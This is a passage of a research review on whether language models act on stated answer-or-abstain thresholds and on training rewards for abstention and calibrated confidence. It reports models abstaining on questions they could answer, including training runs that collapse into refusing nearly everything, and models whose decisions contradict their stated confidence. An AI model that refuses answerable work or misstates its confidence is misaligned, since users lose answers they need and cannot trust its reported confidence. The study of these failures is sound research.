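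Kumaran and colleagues made the task easier by stating the threshold directly. In the last phase of their experiment, they told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and give the answer only if that confidence was above the threshold. According to Moon, the large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. These were the four-option questions described earlier, so a model that followed the rule would not have abstained on any of them. GPT-4o responded to the threshold but seems to have been much more cautious than it required.

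### Penalties of up to 100 points

The models in a later experiment hardly responded to the penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and a reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2. Using a framework called RiskEval, they told each model the penalty for wrong answers, let it answer or abstain, and asked for its confidence. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

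As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the threshold rose from 0.09 to 0.99, but the models kept answering almost everything. Their stated confidence didn't change much either, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is true. Growing confidence therefore can't explain why they kept answering.

Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions and applied the threshold to their stated confidence. These are results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, with scores scaled to make different penalties comparable:

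| Model | Decisions that fit its stated confidence | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold applied to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

This makes it possible to separate two causes of a negative score, ignoring the threshold and overconfidence. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.52 below the 0 it would have received for never answering. When the researchers applied the threshold for it, about two thirds of that shortfall disappeared, and the rest came from overconfidence. GPT-5 nano's losses came almost entirely from ignoring the threshold. Its stated confidence averaged 51%, but at these penalties it should have answered only when its confidence was above about 91%. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted on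 its stated confidence more often than the others, but mainly because that confidence was so high that answering looked justified.

Adding an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The researchers acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not be the estimate it acts on. If GPT-5 nano's stated confidence is 51% but it acts on an estimate of 95%, its decisions are less inconsistent than they look, but the user still loses the points.

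### The reward for abstaining

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied the reward for abstaining as well as the penalty. They gave GPT-5 mini 14,267 questions from PopQA, a dataset with many questions about obscure people and works, and asked for its confidence alongside each answer. The table adds the threshold that each set of points implies, counting an unstated reward as zero:

| Correct / wrong / abstain | Threshold | Questions answered |
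|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / not stated | 0 | 87.8% |
| 1 / 0 / 0.2 | 0.2 | 76.7% |
| 1 / 0 / 0.8 | 0.8 | 73.7% |
| 1 / −1 / not stated | 0.5 | 84.8% |
| 1 / −1 / 0.2 | 0.6 | 68.8% |
| 1 / −1 / 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% |

The model responded much more to whether abstaining earned points than to how many it earned. Offering 0.2 points for abstaining reduced the share of questions answered by 11 to 16 percentage points, and raising the offer to 0.8 reduced it by only another 3 or 4 percentage points. The model also answered more questions at a threshold of 0.5 than at 0.2, because the rule with the 0.5 threshold didn't mention a reward for abstaining.

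Even the small effect of a larger reward may not reflect a response to the threshold. When the researchers multiplied all three numbers by ten, which leaves the threshold unchanged, the share of questions answered fell from 68.9% to 64.0%, a bigger change than they got by raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8.

The penalty had the least effect on how often the model answered. With a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 moves the confidence threshold for answering from 0.7 to 0.994, but the model answered about 69% of the questions at both penalties. A reward of 40 for abstaining had more effect. Since a correct answer earned only 1, the model should not have answered any questions, but the published error rates imply that it still answered about 43% of them.

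General advice worked better than larger point values. Zong and colleagues added five principles to the prompt, such as always telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With the points held at 1, −1 and 0.4, the principles cut the share of questions answered from 68.9% to 56.4%.

The extra abstentions weren't random. After each abstention the model also had to give its best guess, which let the researchers see what it had withheld. With the principles, it held back 64% of its wrong answers and only 19% of its correct ones. GPT-5 mini therefore had a usable sense of when it was likely to be wrong, even though it made little use of the threshold. (It ran with minimal reasoning effort, so it might do better with more time to work out the odds.)

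### Twelve small open models

Moon tested the requirements separately. The main experiment used four open models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) at three stages of training each, making 12 versions. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They answered 1,000 short questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, under the instruction that Kalai and colleagues used in their *Nature* article.

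At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 models scored worse than they would have by never answering, with averages between −0.23 and −1.08. This result doesn't show whether they failed to apply the threshold or misjudged how likely they were to be right. When told always to answer, they were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions, so a model that overestimated its knowledge could have scored this badly even if it applied the threshold correctly.

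To test whether abstaining was an available reply, Moon added one line to the prompt, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", and compared abstention rates on 500 of the questions:

| Model | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.5, with line | t = 0.75, with line | t = 0.9, with line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 versions | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3, final version | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
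| Tulu 3, final version | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 36% | 37% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. An evaluator who had tested only the prompt with the line, at a single threshold, might have concluded that these models were responding strongly to the penalty.

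The line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even without a scoring rule. Other changes in wording also affected abstention. At the same threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 24% of questions when the prompt stated the rule as points lost, on 35% under one paraphrase and on 10% under another. When the prompt gave no threshold and simply told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, they abstained on 55%.

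An abstention rate of 93% had little room to rise, and a flat rate can be correct if a model estimates that nearly all its answers are less than 50% likely to be right. With the line in place, OLMo 3's final version abstained on 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5. Its best guesses on those were right 32% of the time, so that estimate would have been plausible on average. But Phi-4's abstention rate had plenty of room to rise and increased by less than 3 points.

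The decisions on individual questions are harder to defend, because no fixed belief about an answer justifies declining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. Without the extra line, the share of questions with such a reversal averaged 14% and reached 40% for OLMo 3's final version. Moon notes that disregard for the rule is not the only possible explanation, since the stated threshold may have changed the model's beliefs and some reversals may be noise.

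### When the probability is supplied

A model might fail because it can't estimate its chance of being right, so Moon ran a test in which the model only had to compare a stated probability with a threshold. On 50 questions, the prompt showed the model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that this answer was correct (from 20% to 95%), gave the threshold, and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain.

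Moon scored the response so that a model that always followed the rule would get 1 and one that ignored the threshold would get 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. OLMo 3's final version was among the more responsive. At a threshold of 0.5, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated probability was 55%, and this tipping point rose only to 68% at a threshold of 0.9. Tulu 3's tipping point fell as the threshold rose.

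This measure is strict, because a model whose tipping points were all in the right place would score just 0.22 if its behaviour changed gradually around them. Some models' choices also depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the probability they were told, so for them the test didn't fully isolate the comparison.

When the prompt contained only the numbers, with no question or answer, the average rose to 0.18, and the three Tulu 3 versions scored between 0.30 and 0.51. As Wu and colleagues found with the bet on four boxes, models applied the rule better in the abstract than when they had an actual answer in front of them.

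The evidence on whether the models abstained on the right questions is weaker. On average, the models withheld slightly more correct answers than they would have by declining the same number of questions, choosing those where they gave their answer the lowest probability of being true. But the gap varied a lot between models and depended on how the graders counted abstentions.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* is a preprint by one independent researcher, who fixed the main hypotheses in advance but recorded them privately. A language model graded the replies, and its grades matched checked labels on 97% of a random sample of 240. The main limitation is that the tested models are much smaller than those most people use.

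### Why larger models might respond more

The four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. They saw the same instruction as Moon's small models, so wording can't explain that difference. But they still fell well short of following the rule. These are their average scores on the penalty scale, which Moon quotes from the article:

| Model | Stated penalty 3 | Stated penalty 9 |
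|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at a penalty of 9, but its score of −1.01 means that it answered at least 11% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have adjusted very little between the two penalties. If it got 71% of questions right at a penalty of 3, as it did when it wasn't told the rule, then its score of −0.05 implies that it got about 25% wrong. The same replies at a penalty of 9 would have scored −1.57, almost the same as its actual −1.50.

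Scale may be one reason the frontier models responded at all. In three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model made more use of the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on that test and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But this didn't carry over to their decisions about their own answers, as the table of abstention rates shows. Wang and colleagues also found flat abstention rates in much larger models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick.

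A good score at one stated penalty doesn't prove that a model is acting on that penalty. Of the 20 models in Moon's main comparison, only OLMo 2 32B did clearly better than never answering at a threshold of 0.75, with an average of +0.33. Yet it abstained slightly less at 0.9 than at 0.5. Its usual level of caution happened to suit the penalty of 3 that goes with a threshold of 0.75.

Reasoning before answering doesn't appear to be enough to make models act on a stated penalty. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 abstained on 35% of 100 questions at a threshold of 0.75 and on 38% at 0.9, a difference that could easily be chance. The reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 acted against its own stated confidence more often than any other model in the RiskEval test. Wu and colleagues report that reasoning models still needed separate prompts to handle the task well.

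Wording may explain why Wang and colleagues found so little response in strong models. They stated the penalty, so a model had to convert a loss of 9 points into a threshold of 90%, whereas the *Nature* instruction gave the percentage directly. Kumaran and colleagues also stated a percentage, and their large models responded too. However, the RiskEval and *Nature* experiments also used different models and questions, so comparing them can't show how much the wording contributed. Giving the same frontier models the same questions under both wordings would be a fairly easy way to find out.

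The newest model in these studies is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from March 2026. It responded weakly to stated points in tests by Zong and colleagues. The findings of these studies may not hold for later models such as Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.1.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply the threshold, software can apply it instead. Moon told each of the 12 small models always to answer, then applied a filter like the one Terven and colleagues used. The filter releases an answer only if the model's calibrated probability that the answer is true is above the threshold, so raising the threshold can never make it release more answers.

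The table compares it with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions. Gains are on the reward scale, measured against never answering, and the last column is for a perfect filter that releases every correct answer and no wrong ones:

| Threshold | Answered, with line | Answered, with filter | Gain, with line | Gain, with filter | Gain, perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
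| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The filter was clearly better at a threshold of 0.5, mostly because it released many more answers, not because it chose them better. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of. At 0.9 the filter was slightly ahead, but it released almost no answers. These models would be of little use to someone like the planner under either method.

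These results also depend on calibrating the filter on the kind of questions it will later face. When Moon calibrated the filter on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the filter released 29% of the answers, and only about half of those can have been right. It scored 0.066 below never answering and 0.071 below the "I abstain" line. Terven and colleagues saw a similar failure when they moved their calibration from TriviaQA to NQ-Open.

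In the other direction, with the filter calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious but still useful, beating the "I abstain" line by 0.104 at a threshold of 0.5. A business that has to calibrate its filter on questions other than its own should therefore prefer harder ones, because a filter that is too strict loses some good answers, while one that is too lenient can be worse than having no model.

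The filter doesn't need thousands of calibration questions. At a threshold of 0.75, OLMo 3's final version averaged −0.042 on the penalty scale with 100 calibration questions, +0.023 with 200 and +0.036 with 2,540. Without calibration, it averaged −0.887. The removal firm could plausibly collect a few hundred lift capacities from plates it has already photographed, and calibrating its filter on those would be safer than using thousands of trivia questions.

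## Whether one training reward can serve many uses

The wrong penalty is harder to fix in training than in evaluation, because the developer has to train the model again rather than just rescore a test. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each reply and becomes more likely to give the kinds of reply that earned more. It therefore learns to guess if only correct answers are rewarded, and it learns a single confidence cut-off for answering if errors also carry a fixed penalty. The model then applies that cut-off in every conversation, including those with the porter and the planner.

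### A fixed reward for three outcomes

The simplest reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* used it to train separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on difficult mathematics problems, with a different penalty for each copy. The table shows three of the copies, and the last four columns give the points per hundred problems that their results would earn from users with different penalties:

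| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Porter (0.1) | User with 1 | User with 10 | Planner (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 87 | 77 | −25 | −128 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 87 | 81 | 25 | −31 |
| 10 | 63% | 2.75% | 63 | 60 | 35 | 11 |

Only the copy trained with a penalty of 10 is better than no model for someone with the planner's losses, and it leaves someone with the porter's losses 24 points worse off. This design therefore assumes that all users share one threshold and that the developer knows it before training. The same trade-off between coverage and errors appeared when the researchers trained on one set of medical questions and tested on another, MedQA.

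High penalties can also make a model stop answering. In the same paper, a smaller model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything. With a penalty of 10, it was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles by about step 80 of training, but this fell to 10% by step 300.

*KARL* (2026) describes how such a collapse can start. Many training methods sample several replies to each question and compare each reply's reward with the group's average. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always gets a higher reward than answering. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question.

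Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, doesn't prevent a model from giving up answering almost entirely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses L and an abstention earns 0. If the model answers a question with probability s, and the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is s × ((1 + L)q − L). Training adjusts s through an internal number, and the strength of each adjustment is proportional to s(1 − s). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. Che and colleagues show that the penalty's adjustment contains the same factor, so the reward and the penalty both have less effect as the model stops answering.

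This can do harm because the decision to answer depends partly on something shared by all questions, so the model may also stop answering questions it would get right. Suppose L is 3, and a model has a 95% chance of being right on half the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. Answering earns an average of 0.8 on the easy half and −2.6 on the hard half, or −0.9 overall. If training lowers the probability of answering to zero on every question, the average reward rises from −0.9 to 0. A developer watching the average would see steady improvement, although a model that answered only the easy half would earn 0.4.

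Che and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. In a comparison run, they removed the rewards from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000.

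A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, then began answering again after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers had chosen a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points, a condition their theory requires for a collapse. An easier mix might not cause one, which they suggest may explain why TruthRL, an earlier method with a penalty of 1, reduced errors without making its model refuse everything.

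Even without a collapse, the model may not learn the penalty the developer chose. Some training methods divide the rewards in each group of replies by their spread. If only one of 16 replies attempts an answer, the adjusted reward for that answer is about 3.9 if it is right and −3.9 if it is wrong, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, the method trains the model towards answering whenever its chance of being right is above 0.5.

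Several researchers have tried to prevent collapse by adjusting the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of each question. *TIAR* (2026) objects that a reward of 1, 0 and −1 fixes the threshold at 0.5 for every question. It instead rewards abstaining with 1 if all of the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 if half fail and −1 if none do. This strengthens the training signal on very hard and very easy questions, but the threshold is still 0.5, because abstaining earns more than answering only when most attempts fail. The reward in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a method for models that search the web, has the same threshold before its scaling factor and its penalty against collapse are applied. Neither adjustment reflects how much harm an error does. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) comes closer by treating the reward for abstaining as the value of whatever happens next, such as passing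 the question to a person, but the developer still has to set that value.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A developer can avoid choosing a single penalty in training by making the model answer every question and state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

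y − (q − y)².

This is correctness minus the Brier score, which, as explained earlier, rewards both good answers and honest confidence.

Not every proper score works in place of the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, an answer that has a 30% chance of being right earns an average of −0.31 even if the model reports 30% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. In a small prediction task, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time and got nothing right, while one trained with the Brier score got 34.4% right. However, training with the logarithmic score didn't lead to this failure on a more realistic set of questions.

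For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which come with paragraphs of text, some of them irrelevant. They removed some of the useful paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training for correctness. The last column subtracts the Brier score from accuracy, and a figure below zero means that users with evenly spread thresholds would do better with a model that never answers:

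| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy minus Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| TriviaQA | Correctness only | 62.2% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| TriviaQA | RLCR | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| CommonsenseQA | Correctness only | 90.8% | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| CommonsenseQA | RLCR | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| SimpleQA | Correctness only | 12.4% | 0.88 | −0.76 |
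| SimpleQA | RLCR | 12.1% | 0.34 | −0.12 |

RLCR's benefits carried over almost fully to TriviaQA but only partly to SimpleQA, where the model was still far too confident. On CommonsenseQA, an easy test, the RLCR model was too cautious. The model trained only for correctness did better there because its stated confidence is near certainty everywhere and its answers on that test were usually right.

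Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived the same reward by starting from users' thresholds in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. (This group, mostly at ByteDance, is separate from the two other groups led by a Wu.) They stretched the reward scale to run from −1 to 1 and averaged the reward evenly over all thresholds, as in the earlier derivation. RLCR therefore also assumes that users' thresholds all matter equally on this scale.

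The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Accuracy was slightly higher than with training for correctness alone (39.5% versus 36.1%), and calibration error was lower (0.18 versus 0.56). A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5, although GPT-5 solved far more problems.

The researchers then tested the model on SimpleQA without further training and concluded that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. The results only partly support this. The model ranked right answers above wrong ones 70% of the time, up from 56% before training. But it answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.46, nearly all of which must be overconfidence. Its accuracy minus its Brier score was −0.28, so under the reward used in training it would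 have scored better by stating 0% confidence for every answer.

Che and colleagues recommend the same approach as a remedy for collapse, because a model that always answers can't learn to abstain on everything. But they would give correctness more weight. With honest reports, the expected RLCR reward is p², where p is the chance of being right. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 on a hard question adds only 0.01, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. If a correct answer earns 2 instead of 1, these gains become 0.11 and 0.27, which creates a stronger incentive to improve on hard questions. When they tested this reward, coverage, accuracy and calibration all improved. However, they read the model's confidence from its internal state, and don't know whether the method would work as well with confidence stated in words.

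### Training with the threshold in the prompt

If a model could learn to follow a threshold in its prompt, the removal firm could set it at 95% and the porter's app at 9%. Someone would have to state the threshold for each use, but the developer wouldn't need to know it in advance. The main difficulty has been training models to follow the threshold.

Wu and colleagues tried this before they turned to stated confidence. For each training question, they drew a new threshold between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty for errors. The model hardly responded to the threshold and abstained too often, even when the prompt said that errors carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that changing thresholds add to training. The size of the penalties may also have contributed. If thresholds are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, 1% of questions have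 a penalty above 99, and the average penalty has no upper limit. Until a model learns to use the threshold, training therefore strongly favors abstaining on every question.

*Honesty over Accuracy* used only five penalties, between 0 and 10, and had more success. Its single model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but the effect was weak and the model didn't match the copies trained for one penalty each. A model that ignored the stated penalty would do best to assume the average, 3.6, which gives a threshold of about 0.78. That threshold would be much too high for the porter and too low for the planner.

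Moon used example decisions in place of rewards. The examples told OLMo 3 to answer a TriviaQA question only if its calibrated chance of being right was above the stated threshold, which was 0.5 or 0.9. Moon then tested it at other thresholds too, and compared it with a version trained at four thresholds:

| Stated threshold | Answered, trained at 0.5 and 0.9 | Answered, trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 |
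|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% |

The model trained at two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although it should answer more at a lower threshold. The model trained at four thresholds did answer more at lower thresholds, and it scored better than never answering at 0.4 and 0.6, which it hadn't seen in training. But it did no better than never answering at 0.75, and at every unseen threshold, its decisions fit the training rule at least as well with a neighbouring trained threshold as with the unseen one. It also had 50% more training examples, so the extra thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

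The learned caution was fragile in both versions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt at a threshold of 0.75, the share of questions answered rose to about 93%. A firm that relied on this training could lose that caution through a seemingly harmless edit to the system message.

The results were better on Qwen2.5-7B, where training at two thresholds raised the score at 0.75, a threshold not used in training, from −0.054 to +0.088, though Moon ran this only once. Training the model to state calibrated confidence also worked on Qwen but failed on OLMo 3, where two of three trained versions gave 29% confidence for almost every answer. These experiments therefore don't show that models are unable to learn to follow a threshold, or that training for stated confidence is always easier.

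### Who chooses the threshold after training

Training for honest confidence removes the need to choose one penalty in advance. Each business can apply its own threshold to the same model and change it later without retraining.

But someone still has to choose that threshold, and the reward has already given some thresholds more weight than others. Wu and colleagues also tried a reward that puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. On one set of mathematics problems, that version improved the ratio of right to wrong answers more, while the evenly weighted version was better calibrated. (They used a different training algorithm for each, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.)

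A model trained for one penalty may also serve its intended user better. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, the copies trained for a single penalty matched an RLCR-style model when errors carried no penalty and beat it when they did, especially at high penalties. The researchers were testing their own method, but the result is plausible because a model trained for one penalty only has to judge whether its chance of being right is above one cut-off. The extra training could be worthwhile for a firm whose errors have very serious consequences and whose questions are all of one kind.

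A company that runs a general chatbot can't train a copy for every user, and it often doesn't know what an answer will be used for. It could show the model's confidence and let users decide whether to accept each answer, but then it relies on them to use the number well. If it hides answers below some confidence level, it has chosen a threshold for everyone, even if the model was trained without one.
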